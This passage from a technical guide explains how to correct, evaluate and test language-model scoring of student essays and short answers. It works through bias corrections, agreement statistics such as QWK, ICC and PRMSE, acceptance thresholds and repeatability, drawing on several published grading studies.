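The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the model's score and the human score. For the raw scores, the 6-point leniency contributes 6² = 36 to that average, and the remaining disagreement contributes 12² + 6² − 2 × 0.6 × 12 × 6 = 93.6. The total is 129.6, so the typical error is 11.4. Subtracting 6 from each score removes the 36 and leaves 93.6, which is why this crude correction does nearly as well as regression.

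Matching does worse because it rescales the model's mistakes along with its sound judgements. A raw 72 is one standard deviation above the model's mean, so matching converts it to the score one standard deviation above the human mean, which is also 72. But the model's scores correlate with human scores at only 0.6, and some essays get a raw 72 by mistake. Human scores for essays with a raw 72 average about 67.2, which is the score regression gives them.

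Regression also has a drawback, which is that it can fail too few essays. If the scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is 40, the experts would fail about one essay in 20. Matching would fail the same share, though not always the same essays, while regression would fail fewer than one in 300. An examiner who needs realistic numbers of passes and top grades may prefer matching, while a tutor who wants the best estimate for one student should use regression.

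Neither method brings the scores of the best essays close to the experts' scores. Essays that the experts would score at 84 get a raw average of 73.2 from the model, which becomes 74.4 after matching and 68.6 after regression. Every correction in the table is an increasing linear function of the raw score, so none of them changes how the model ranks students, even where it ranked them wrongly.

As with the physics essays, a low error here is weak evidence that the model scores well, because giving every essay a 60 without reading it would produce a typical error of 12, only slightly worse than the model's raw 11.4.

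### What happened when researchers tried these corrections

Much the same happens with real marks as in the example. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, fitted corrections on 153 psychology assignments from three British universities and tested them on another 608. Claude Opus 4.6 marked too harshly. Adding 3.9 points to each mark cut the average error from 7.4 points to 6.7 and raised QWK from 0.39 to 0.46. Matching the mean and spread of its marks to those of the examiners' marks raised QWK further, to 0.49, but increased the average error to 7.6, above the uncorrected 7.4. A builder who reports only QWK would choose the matched marks without noticing that they were further from the examiners' marks on average.

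Sunkavalli found that a shift also gave most of the improvement on the Brazilian essays, cutting the typical error, averaged over the models, from 191 points to 160. A straight-line correction cut it to 154, but the difference between the two corrections is too small to be sure of. A more flexible method, which gives each essay the human score at the same percentile, cut the error only to 178, because it requires more estimates and 100 human-scored essays were too few to make them accurately.

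Serious errors remained after the correction. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap models originally failed 56% of all the essays despite their passing human scores. After its scores were shifted, it still misclassified about a quarter of the essays, wrongly failing 10% and wrongly passing 16%. The human scores came from practice websites and are imperfect, so some of these errors may be the human scorers' instead of the model's.

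### How many human-scored essays a correction needs

A large bias in a model's scores can be detected from very few essays. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight models on nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. Essays in one collection had a single overall score, while in the other two, people had scored separate traits such as organisation or grammar.

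The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a QWK of 0.60 on overall scores. When it scored six traits in essays by learners of English, it did nearly as well on cohesion (0.57) but much worse on grammar (0.20) and on conventions such as punctuation (0.22). It scored both about a full point too low on a five-point scale. It remained harsh whether the prompt gave only the trait names or the full rubric. The researchers suggest that human raters forgive slips when the meaning is clear. They also note that the prompts did not say who the writers were, so the models may have held learners to a native speaker's standard.

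The bias on cohesion was only about a tenth of a point, so a single shift to the total score would not have fixed the trait scores. The builder has to correct each trait separately, especially if the system will turn low trait scores into advice.

Kucia and colleagues then asked how many human-scored essays it takes to detect a bias. They started with five essays, estimated the average bias with a margin of error, and added five more at a time until the range excluded zero. For the six-trait learner essays, five were enough for nearly every combination of model, trait and prompt. For the overall scores, the median was 10 essays, but a tenth of the combinations needed about 176 or more and one needed 1,460. That combination, Llama 3.1 70B with the full rubric, had a bias of only 0.05 of a point, which is hardly worth correcting.

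The figure of five is probably too optimistic. Margins of error from five essays are unreliable, and checking again after every five makes it more likely that a chance difference will be mistaken for bias. Measuring a bias well also takes more essays than detecting it. In the worked example, the gap between the model's score and the human score varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 9.7. A shift estimated from 25 essays would typically be off by about 2 points (9.7 divided by the square root of 25), and one estimated from 100 essays by about 1. Sunkavalli's results fit this pattern. Using 10 essays cut the typical error from 191 to 167, and going from 30 to 100 reduced it by only two more points.

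Each model version needs its own correction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 had, so applying the older version's correction to the newer version's scores would have wrongly suggested that students' writing had become much worse.

Rangel and Davalos got much larger gains by also using essay length. They combined the average score of their three best models with the number of words, then used 100 human-scored essays to set the boundaries between score levels. QWK rose to 0.76, about the level of agreement between two human raters. In one case, all three models gave a 610-word essay a 3, the formula raised it to a 4, and the human score was 5. But length alone reached 0.69, and a similar correction without length reached only 0.62, so much of the improvement came from copying the human raters' preference for long essays. Students who learned of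 the formula could gain marks by padding their essays, and the researchers advise against using length for decisions that matter.

### Averaging runs and combining models

Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation. If a quarter of the variance in the worked example's model scores is random, averaging four runs raises the correlation with the human scores from 0.60 to 0.67 and cuts the typical error after regression from 9.6 to 9.0. The mean stays at 66 because the model is lenient in every run. The spread shrinks slightly, to 5.4, so if the system will use averaged scores, the builder has to fit the correction to them.

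Thelwall and Mohammadi found that averaging five runs improved the ranking of journal articles in all 16 of their tests. This may be partly because averages break ties: three articles that would each get a 3 in a single run might average 2.8, 3.0 and 3.4. Averaging did less for Sunkavalli's models, most of which were already consistent after one run. On three of the four American essay sets, even the average of three runs was further from a trained rater's scores than a second trained rater's scores were.

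Combining different models helps only if they make different mistakes, and often they don't. In the British study, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. Their combined mark was no more accurate than the best single model's. Rangel and Davalos also found no gain, with a QWK of 0.594 for the median of their three best models and 0.604 for the best model alone. Thelwall and Mohammadi found small gains from combining models when they used one author's scores as the standard, but the gains were less clear when they used department averages.

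There is still a case for combining the models' scores, because the best model differed from one university to the next and the average of all three came close to the best at every university. Corsi and colleagues describe this as insurance for a builder who cannot tell in advance which model will work best. However, agreement among the models is not a sign that they are right, since they agreed most at the university where they were least accurate.

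A third option is to use the probabilities from which the model draws its answer, if the service exposes them. If the model assigns 30% to a score of 3, 50% to 4 and 20% to 5, the probability-weighted score is 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.9. A single run would most often return 4. Thelwall and Mohammadi suggest that averaging many runs works because it recovers the same information indirectly. The method probably helps less with a model that reasons first, since its reasoning may have settled on one number before it writes the score. Asking a model to write out its own probabilities is a poor substitute. When Corsi and colleagues tried this, marks chosen from the stated probabilities agreed with the examiners less well than a plain average did.

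### Comparative judgement

Correcting a model's scores cannot fix a bad ranking, but comparative judgement, in which the rater reads two responses and picks the better one, might produce a better ranking. A model's general harshness should not affect which response it picks, and the model cannot give both responses a score near the middle of the scale.

A statistical model then turns many such choices into a score for each response. *Pair2Score* (2026) names the Bradley–Terry model of 1952 as the classic one. It gives every response a quality value and sets the chance that A beats B at 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their values. Equal responses each win half the time, and a response one unit better wins 73% of the time. The program looks for the values that best fit the choices.

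Comparing essays in pairs produces a ranking with distances but no grades. *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?*, from the British exam board AQA, explains that examiners can add scripts that exemplify the grade boundaries and read the grades off from those, so human-scored work is still necessary. A hundred essays also make 4,950 possible pairs, so systems compare only a sample. Ten comparisons per essay would take 500 prompts, because each prompt compares two essays.

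Independent evidence is promising but mixed. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) had models compare sampled pairs of essays and trained a small network to turn the choices into scores. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports that this method reached a QWK of 0.633 with Llama 3.1 8B on essays by learners of English, against 0.021 for direct scoring. But direct scoring was easy to improve on because it did barely better than chance, and the model is small and old.

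A review of legal grading, *SoK* (2026), describes a test with answers written at three quality levels. Practising attorneys recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly by comparing pairs and barely at all by scoring with a rubric. GPT-5.4 also agreed more closely with the attorneys' ordering when it compared pairs. But on American exams, comparing pairs with a rubric did only as well as ordinary rubric grading. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) reports that, in the related task of judging written feedback on essays, GPT-5.5 agreed with experts on 79% of 136 pairs when it compared the two texts directly, but on 92% when it checked each text against a list of yes-or-no items.

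The largest figures come from No More Marking, a company that sells comparative judgement to schools. Its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* covers about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 British secondary schools. The AI agreed with 83% of 133,983 choices by teachers. *The black box of AI assessment*, by two of the company's leaders, Christodoulou and Wheadon, puts agreement between two people at about 85% for creative writing. The company says it first had models mark each piece separately and got baffling errors, but it gives no figures for that trial, so its data do not show how much comparing pieces helped. The company itself also judged who was at fault in the biggest disagreements, and blamed the humans for all of them. It recommends that people still make 10% of the judgements.

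Asking a model to compare two answers introduces other biases. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) lists three from earlier research: the order of the answers can affect the model's choice, longer answers tend to win, and models favour text they wrote themselves. Running each pair in both orders reveals the order effect. The other two biases are harder to remove, and models' preference for their own text matters wherever students may have used AI to write. Choosing between two essays also does not identify what either student should change, so a system that gives advice still needs a rubric.

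## Measuring agreement with human raters

After fixing the prompt and any correction, the builder runs the model on the held-out set and measures how close its scores are to the human ones. Researchers use about ten statistics for this. The same system can look excellent on one and worthless on another, so it helps to see them all calculated on the same data.

### One set of scores, ten statistics

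Suppose a human and a model have each scored 100 short answers 0, 1 or 2.

| | Model gave 0 | Model gave 1 | Model gave 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gave 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| Human gave 1 | 4 | 40 | 6 | 50 |
| Human gave 2 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 14 | 60 | 26 | 100 |

The 68 answers on the diagonal (10 + 40 + 18) received identical scores. The scores differ by one point on another 30 answers and by two points on 2 answers.

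The human scores have a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.70, and the model's have a mean of 1.12 and a standard deviation of 0.62. Their covariance, from which the correlation is calculated, is 0.248. The next table gives the formulas and results. For comparison, it includes a second "model" that gives every answer a 1. The ICC formulas are for two raters and a large sample.

| Statistic | Formula | Model | Everyone gets 1 |
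|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | identical scores ÷ all responses | 68% | 50% |
| Within-one-point agreement | scores at most 1 apart ÷ all responses | 98% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | (exact agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | 0.46 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | 1 − (average squared difference ÷ the same average expected by chance) | 0.57 | 0 |
| Correlation | covariance ÷ (human SD × model SD) | 0.57 | undefined |
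| ICC, consistency | 2 × covariance ÷ (human variance + model variance) | 0.57 | 0 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | as above, with the squared difference in means added to the divisor | 0.57 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | average size of the difference, ignoring its sign | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Standardised mean difference | (model mean − human mean) ÷ human SD | 0.03 | −0.14 |
| Bland–Altman limits | average difference ± 1.96 × SD of the differences | −1.2 to 1.2 | −1.5 to 1.3 |

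Within-one-point agreement ranks the useless model above the real one. On a three-point scale, two scores differ by more than a point only when one is 0 and the other is 2, so a rater who always gives a 1 is always within a point. Two raters who picked scores at random would agree within one point 78% of the time on a three-point scale, 63% on a four-point scale and 44% on a six-point scale.

This matters because reports often lead with the figure. Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026), in *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, assessed a scoring model that New Zealand's qualifications authority built for a national writing test. The model's scores, on a scale of 1 to 4, were within one point of the human marker's 99.8% of the time. A program that gave every essay a 3 would also have been within one point on every essay except those that markers scored 1.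 The model's average kappa was 0.52 and its QWK 0.72, which are respectable but far from perfect.

Exact agreement is harder to inflate, but it counts a two-point miss the same as a one-point miss. It also rises when the scale is short or most responses deserve the same score. For that reason, the Educational Testing Service guide *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021) warns that the same percentage on two tests does not mean the same accuracy.

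### Allowing for chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The human scored 20% of the answers as 0, and the model scored 14% as 0. If they had scored independently, they would both have scored 0.20 × 0.14 = 2.8% of the answers as 0. The same calculation gives 30% for a score of 1 and 7.8% for a score of 2, so chance agreement is 40.6%. Observed agreement was 68%, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.406) ÷ (1 − 0.406) = 0.46.

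Kappa still counts all misses equally, whatever their size. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) uses squared differences, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. The 30 one-point misses and 2 two-point misses add up to 30 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 38, an average of 0.38 per answer. Independent scoring with the same number of answers at each score would average 0.876, so QWK is 1 − 0.38 ÷ 0.876 = 0.57. The two larger misses have a big effect on QWK, which would have been 0.63 if the model had given those two answers a 1.

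QWK does not show where on the scale the errors fall. If a 0 is a fail, this model passed 10 of the 20 answers that the human failed, and failed only 4 of the 80 that the human passed. For an exam meant to keep unsafe practitioners away from patients, that difference matters more than anything in the second table. Only the raw counts show it, so any report on a scoring system should print them.

Kappa and QWK can also drop sharply when nearly all responses deserve the same score. Suppose two raters check whether 100 trainees washed their hands. Both say yes for 90 trainees, and they disagree on the other ten, with each rater saying yes to five. They agree on 90%, but kappa is −0.05, because two raters who each say yes 95% of the time would agree about that often by chance. Kilem Gwet's coefficient estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.89. The higher figure isn't necessarily the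 better guide, since these raters never agreed that a trainee had failed to wash. In the worked example, Gwet's coefficient is 0.55 for the real model and 0.37 for the one that gives everyone a 1.

### Order, distance and shift

Correlation misses severity, as the Brazilian essays showed, and it misses compression too.

The two forms of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) differ in whether they count a constant gap between raters as disagreement. Suppose a model marks every essay exactly 10 points below the human, and both sets of marks have a standard deviation of 10. The consistency form ignores the gap and gives 1, while the absolute-agreement form includes it and gives 2 × 100 ÷ (100 + 100 + 10²) = 0.67. Consistency is enough for ranking candidates, but a fixed pass mark requires absolute agreement. If a paper reports "the ICC" without naming the form, readers can't tell whether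 the model marked more harshly than the human. The absolute-agreement form is also almost the same calculation as quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), so reporting both adds little evidence.

Mean absolute error is the easiest figure to explain to a teacher, because it is expressed in marks. It doesn't show whether the model is too harsh or too lenient, and it favours a model that stays near the middle of the scale.

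The standardised mean difference compares only average scores, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. In New Zealand, the model's average was 0.12 standard deviations below the markers'. That small gap was itself an average over four writing tasks and four criteria, and the gap for content on one task was 0.45.

A Bland–Altman plot can show patterns that these averages hide. It plots each response as a dot, with the average of its two scores on the horizontal axis and the model's score minus the human's on the vertical axis. In the worked example the average difference is only 0.02. But the model scores on average 0.33 higher than the human among answers whose two scores average 0.5, and 0.33 lower among those that average 1.5. The dots therefore slope downwards, which is a sign of compression. The limits in the table should contain about 95% of the differences, and here they span more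 than half the scale. The plot does not show whether that is acceptable. On a three-point scale many dots also land on the same spot, so each spot needs a number or a dot size that shows how many responses it represents.

The statistics above treat the human score as correct, but proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) compares the model's score with the true score, meaning the average a response would get from an unlimited number of human raters. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) defines PRMSE as 1 minus the ratio of the model's average squared error to the variance of the true scores. It is 1 if the model's scores all match the true scores and 0 if the model gives every response the average true score.

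Estimating PRMSE requires a second human score for some of the responses. Suppose two humans' scores for the 100 answers correlate at 0.8. Then 80% of the human variance of 0.49, or 0.392, reflects real differences, and the other 0.098 is rater error. Subtracting that error from the model's average squared difference of 0.38 leaves 0.282, so the PRMSE is 1 − 0.282 ÷ 0.392 = 0.28. A model with a QWK of 0.57 can therefore remove little more than a quarter of the squared error of giving everyone the same score. Tian and colleagues found a similar QWK of 0.56 and PRMSE of 0.30 when they tested GPT-5 Mini on answers about reading passages.

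Rounding can change several of these figures, so the builder should test the scores in the form users will see. Dong and colleagues point out that the programming languages Python and R round 2.5 down to 2 but 3.5 up to 4, which few students would consider fair.

### Why human agreement is the yardstick

An essay has no correct score apart from what qualified people would give it, and they often disagree, which limits how well any model can appear to do. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.64, even a perfect model would correlate with either rater at only 0.80, the square root of 0.64. A correlation of 0.80 would therefore be excellent on that task but poor on the Massachusetts mathematics questions, where human raters correlate at 0.95 to 0.97, according to Tian and colleagues.

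Agreement between human markers has to be measured on the same responses as agreement between the model and markers. The New Zealand review concluded that the model agreed with markers better than markers usually agree with each other, but it took the human QWK of about 0.6 from published research and a trial of a different writing test. It also analysed only essays close to the pass boundary, because people had marked no others. It is unknown how well two markers would have agreed on those essays.

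Matching human agreement is also weak evidence of good scoring when the humans barely agree, as with the physics essays whose markers' rankings were almost uncorrelated. McCaffrey and colleagues treat agreement between humans of about 0.30 or less as a sign that the raters may not be able to apply the rubric. They add that when the human QWK is below 0.60, the scoring programs they train on those ratings are nearly always too inaccurate to use.

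### The Paris short-answer study

In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 902 answers to 12 questions from Sorbonne University medical-school exams on the liver and digestive system. Two specialists in the field and a radiologist, all of whom co-wrote the paper, scored every answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and again at least three months later. The reference was the majority score from the first round, or 0.5 if all three scores differed.

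The models received the question, examples of correct answers, the scoring scale and any guidelines written for human graders. Each prompt contained many students' answers to one question, so an answer's score may have depended partly on the others in the batch. The models' ranges in the table cover two runs, except for GPT-4.5, which has one result.

| Comparison | QWK | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
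| One grader with another | 0.90–0.92 | 0.05–0.07 |
| One grader with the majority vote | 0.95–0.97 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the majority vote | 0.88–0.90 | 0.06–0.07 |
| "GPT-4o3" (apparently OpenAI's o3) with the majority vote | 0.82–0.89 | 0.07–0.09 |
| GPT-5 with the majority vote | 0.77–0.79 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Mistral Pro with the majority vote | 0.56–0.63 | 0.22–0.25 |
| GPT-4.5 with the majority vote | 0.54 | 0.26 |
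| GPT-4o with the majority vote | 0.29–0.31 | 0.37–0.39 |

Agreement with human raters varied widely between models, and a school that chose GPT-4o for its popularity would have got almost worthless scores. Claude Sonnet 4 was also consistent, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.93 between its two runs.

Sidali and colleagues describe the two best models as near human level, comparing Claude's agreement with the graders' majority vote (0.88 to 0.90) to the agreement between two graders (0.90 to 0.92). This comparison favors the model because a majority vote removes many of the slips that a single grader makes, so any competent rater will agree with the vote more closely than with one colleague. The graders' own agreement with the vote was 0.95 to 0.97, but those figures are inflated because each grader helped decide the vote.

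The fair figure for a human lies between the two. A rough calculation that treats the vote as an average of three equally good graders suggests that a fourth grader of the same quality would agree with it at about 0.94. By that estimate, Claude agreed well with the vote, but less well than a human colleague would. A builder can avoid the problem by comparing the model with each grader separately, then comparing the average with the agreement between pairs of graders. Alternatively, the builder can leave out one grader at a time and compare both that grader and the model with the remaining two.

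Four of the five questions on which the humans agreed least were also the ones on which the two best models did worst. These questions didn't have the longest or the most varied answers. The researchers suspect that some questions were imprecise or came with incomplete guidelines, in which case a better model would not help much. Builders can therefore calculate human agreement for each question before running any model and use it as an early warning of where automated scoring will fail.

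### When the human score may be the wrong one

Agreement statistics count every human mistake against the model. *Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation* (Nogales, Denizon and colleagues, 2026) examines how often that happens. The study used 79 medical records that students at a university in Madrid had written in Spanish after interviewing simulated patients. The rubric had 48 yes-or-no items (49 for the headache case), such as whether the record gave the patient's name and age. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged one item per prompt.

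Claude agreed with the professors' original marks on 85.0% of 3,582 items when the prompt made it reason through four checks first. The professors marked about 73% of the items "yes", so always answering "yes" would have matched them equally often. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.59, and Claude agreed with only about 60% of the professors' "no" marks. A prompt with a single example raised overall agreement slightly, to 86.4%.

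Three experienced medical professors then re-examined 536 disagreements and sided with the model in 342 of them (63.8%). Counting those as correct raised the model's accuracy to 94.6%. In most of the overturned cases, the model had found a detail that the original marker had recorded as missing. The researchers note that such details can appear in an unexpected part of a student's narrative, where a human marker easily overlooks them.

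The finding that human markers miss things is believable and useful, but the model's estimated accuracy of 94.6% is probably too high. The reviewers looked only at disagreements, so the review could raise the estimate but never lower it. If the model and the original marker had made the same mistake on 5% of the items they agreed on, the true figure would be about 90%. Some marks may also have been overturned because the model and the professors followed different rules. Before the main test, the researchers clarified in the prompt that a symptom counts as mentioned even if the record says the patient does not have it. The professors had marked the records before the study, possibly without that clarification.

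It is unclear when the reviewers saw the model's reasons. According to the study's methods, they first judged each item independently and consulted those reasons only for the final decision. The results, however, describe them as reviewing the model's arguments and confirming 342. If they read the arguments first, they saw a fluent case for the model's judgment and none for the original marker's, because the marker had left no reasons.

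Whether that makes the judgement unfair depends on the item. If the model quotes the line where the student recorded swollen ankles, the reviewer can check that evidence directly. Hiding the model's reason might only lead the reviewer to miss the line, as the first marker did. For an item such as whether the record is orderly and clear, the model's reason is an opinion, and a reviewer who agrees with it may simply have been persuaded.

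In a better procedure, reviewers first decide without seeing the reasons, then read them and decide again. The difference between the two rounds shows how much the reasons changed their minds, and checking the quoted lines shows whether those reasons were backed by evidence. Including items on which the model and the marker agreed would keep reviewers from knowing which items are disputed and would also uncover shared mistakes. Texas has a stricter rule for its state tests. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, human scorers do not see the automated system's score for the responses it passes to them, so that their judgement stays independent.

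### Acceptance thresholds

Testing organisations began setting numerical thresholds for automated scoring long before language models. Most of these thresholds come from a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer, which Casabianca and colleagues summarise.

| Statistic | Threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|
| QWK or correlation with human scores | At least 0.70 | Williamson, Xi and Breyer; Texas uses the QWK version for total essay scores |
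| Fall in QWK compared with two humans | Less than 0.10 | Williamson, Xi and Breyer; also used in Texas |
| Standardised mean difference | No more than 0.15 either way | Williamson, Xi and Breyer; also used in Texas |
| Exact agreement | No more than 5.25 percentage points below two humans | Texas, from a 2015 rule of PARCC, a group of American states with shared tests |
| PRMSE | At least 0.70; about 0.95 to replace a human rater directly | McCaffrey and colleagues |

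The justification for the figure of 0.70 is weak. A correlation of 0.70 means that the model's scores account for about half the variation in the human scores (0.70² = 0.49), and the choice of half is a convention.

The rules can also give conflicting results. If two humans had reached a QWK of 0.65 on the worked example, the model's 0.57 would pass the test of being within 0.10 of the human figure but fail the test of reaching 0.70. The program that gives everyone a 1 passes the test on means, with a gap of −0.14. If the builder instead divides the difference in means by the pooled spread of both sets of scores, as Texas does, the gap becomes −0.20 and the program fails.

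No threshold suits every purpose, partly because the statistics depend on the scale. QWK tends to be lower on short scales and exact agreement higher, so McCaffrey and colleagues suggest that a lower QWK threshold may be reasonable for items with few score points. The choice of threshold also depends on how much each score affects the overall result. Casabianca and colleagues added errors to the automated scores on one item, a picture description, in an English proficiency test with 11,532 test-takers. With that item's PRMSE reduced to 0.53, 97% of test-takers received the same proficiency level on the full 32-item test as they did with human scoring, compared with 90% on a 16-item version.

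McCaffrey and colleagues suggest that a PRMSE of 0.75 could be enough for a high-stakes writing test with two tasks, because each automated score was averaged with a human one and the testing programme had years of experience with a similar scoring model. In their second example, a low-stakes test in which the machine alone scored each written answer, the threshold was 0.80 on a closely related measure. They say it might have been 0.90 or 0.95 if the test had had fewer tasks and serious consequences.

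An acceptable total score is weak evidence that the item scores can support advice, because errors on separate items partly cancel out in the total of a long test. A tutoring system may comment on every rubric item, and each wrong item score can produce a wrong comment. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* argues more broadly that agreement statistics alone cannot establish the amount or type of rater inaccuracy.

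Thresholds are still useful. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend treating them as prompts for a closer look and advise everyone involved to agree on them before seeing the results. Otherwise, people may be tempted to choose whichever statistic the system passes.

### How many responses the test needs

A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain a figure from a sample is. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of samples. For the 100 answers in the worked example, the interval is about 59% to 77% for the exact agreement of 68%, and about 0.41 to 0.72 for the QWK of 0.57. The QWK interval is wide enough to include both a poor model and one that just passes. The interval for the standardised mean difference is −0.14 to 0.20, so 100 answers are too few to show that the model meets the 0.15 rule, even though its mean score is close to the human raters' mean.

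Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many responses. The closer a model's measured agreement is to the threshold, the more responses a builder needs. Based on the intervals in the Paris study, a builder would need roughly 120 responses for the whole interval to lie above 0.70 if the model's measured QWK is 0.80, and more than 500 if it is 0.75.

A large sample can still have too few responses at the scores that matter most. In the worked example, the model passed half of the failing answers, but there were only 20 of them, so the interval runs from about 30% to 70%. A builder who cares about fails should collect extra weak responses and report their results separately, because adding them to the main sample would change its mix of scores and therefore its QWK.

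Confidence intervals also leave out some kinds of uncertainty. Sidali and colleagues calculated theirs by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of random samples from the existing answers and measuring how much the result varies. For "GPT-4o3" the interval was 0.79 to 0.86 on the first run and 0.87 to 0.91 on the second. These intervals don't overlap, although the model and the answers were the same. They accounted for the choice of answers but not for the model's variation between runs. They probably also understate the uncertainty about new exams, because the 902 answers came from only 12 questions. A builder who plans to use the system on new questions should therefore have experts score answers to many questions, with fewer answers to each.

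## Testing whether scores change when they should not

Builders can test for the kind of instability that "GPT-4o3" showed between its two runs in the Paris study. They keep the quality of the responses fixed, change something that should not affect the scores, and count how many scores change.

Most of these tests compare the model's scores with each other, so they can use hundreds of responses that no expert has scored. The first test repeats an identical run to give a baseline for the rest. If 10% of scores change between identical runs and 12% change after the builder rewords the prompt, the new wording accounts for little of the change.

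| What changes | How to run the test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The run | Score the same 100 responses five times, on different days and at different hours | Share of responses with the same score every time, largest range, Fleiss kappa, changes between pass and fail |
| The other responses in the prompt | Score each response alone, then in three random batches | Share of scores that differ between batches, and between a batch and scoring alone |
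| The prompt wording | Rephrase the instructions, reorder the rubric items, add or remove a persona | Share of scores that change, and the change in the average |
| The model version | Score the same responses with the old and the new version | Average difference, and agreement with experts before and after |
| Length or style | Rewrite responses without changing the score they deserve, and have an expert confirm this | Average difference between original and rewrite, for each kind of rewrite |
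| The writer's language background | Compare groups of writers whose responses earned the same expert score | Each group's average model score at each expert score, and wrong fails in each group |

### Measuring repeatability

Repeatability is how closely a model's scores agree when it scores the same response more than once. The simplest measure is the share of responses that get the same score in every run. Fleiss' kappa works for any number of runs. It calculates the share of pairs of runs that agree on each response, averages these shares across responses, and then corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does.

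A model can do well on the ICC, which compares noise with the real differences between responses, but badly on Fleiss kappa. Suppose it scores each of three summaries five times on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Summary | Scores in five runs |
|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 |

The five runs on each summary make ten pairs, six of which agree, so observed agreement is 60%. Of the 15 scores, four are 0, six are 1 and five are 2, so chance agreement is (4/15)² + (6/15)² + (5/15)², or 34%. Fleiss kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34) = 0.39, but the ICC for the average of the five runs is 0.94.

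The ICC is high partly because every stray score is only one point off, which is small compared with the differences between the summaries, whereas Fleiss kappa counts a one-point difference as complete disagreement. Averaging five runs also raises the ICC by removing much of the noise. The ICC for a single run is only 0.75, and a builder whose system will score each response once should report that figure.

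Finer scales widen the gap between the ICC and exact agreement. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had a GPT model score 996 science answers three times. The ICC for the average was 0.977, but any two runs gave the same score only 36% of the time. Scores ranged from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.2 because each was the average of five rubric items. The typical difference between runs was 0.24, little more than one step, which would hardly matter for practice feedback.

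### The Berlin study

Stadler and colleagues tested how repeatable model scores are and how well they match the experts' scores. Four models each scored 122 student summaries of six virtual patients, five times with each of four prompts. Each summary was scored on six rubric items, for a total of 58,560 scores. The prompts came with or without three scored examples, and with or without an instruction to think step by step. The prompt with both also gave the experts' reasons for the example scores. In the table, the ranges for the ICC and Fleiss kappa cover all four prompts.

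| Model | ICC, average of five runs | Fleiss kappa | Exact match with experts, rubric only | Exact match, examples and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 59% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 0.92–0.99 | 0.59–0.94 | 58% | 67% |
| Mistral Large | 0.92–0.98 | 0.66–0.91 | 76% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88–0.92 | 0.32–0.52 | 48% | 60% |

The three large models' scores were highly repeatable, especially Claude's. Mistral 7B, a small model that the researchers ran on their institution's own computers, combined a high ICC with a low Fleiss kappa, as in the worked example. The ICC for a single run equals ICC / (5 − 4 × ICC), where ICC is the value for five runs. This turns Mistral 7B's 0.88 into 0.59 and its 0.92 into 0.70. Neither the ICC nor kappa uses the experts' scores, so a high ICC with a low kappa cannot show a systematic bias relative to the experts, although Stadler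 and colleagues suggest that it points to one.

A model can repeat the same wrong score every time. Given only the rubric, Claude had a Fleiss kappa of 1.00 across five runs but matched the experts on only 59% of scores. About 300 of the 732 scores in each run differed from the experts', and they were practically the same 300 in every run. More runs would not have exposed these errors, and averaging would not have reduced them. Poor repeatability is enough reason to reject a scorer, but accepting one also requires comparing its scores with experts'.

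Every model matched the experts best when the prompt contained both examples and reasons. The gain was 12 percentage points for Claude and Mistral 7B but only one for Mistral Large. For Mistral Large, examples without reasons lowered Gwet's coefficient of agreement from 0.82 to 0.73, and adding the reasons raised it to 0.85. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the rubric-only prompt changed little. The models had instructions to return only scores, which probably left them no room to reason in writing.

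Agreement also varied widely between rubric items, which the overall figures don't show. Given only the rubric, Mistral 7B agreed with the experts on medical descriptors better than any other model, with a coefficient of 0.88. But its coefficient was only 0.04 on the much simpler question of whether the student had identified the patient. Claude's coefficient on that question stayed above 0.96 with every prompt.

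Each set of five runs took only an hour or two, so the study cannot show whether the scores would have been the same a week later. It also gives no figure for agreement between the two experts, who had settled on one score for each item. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much the best result of 77% could be improved.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same score

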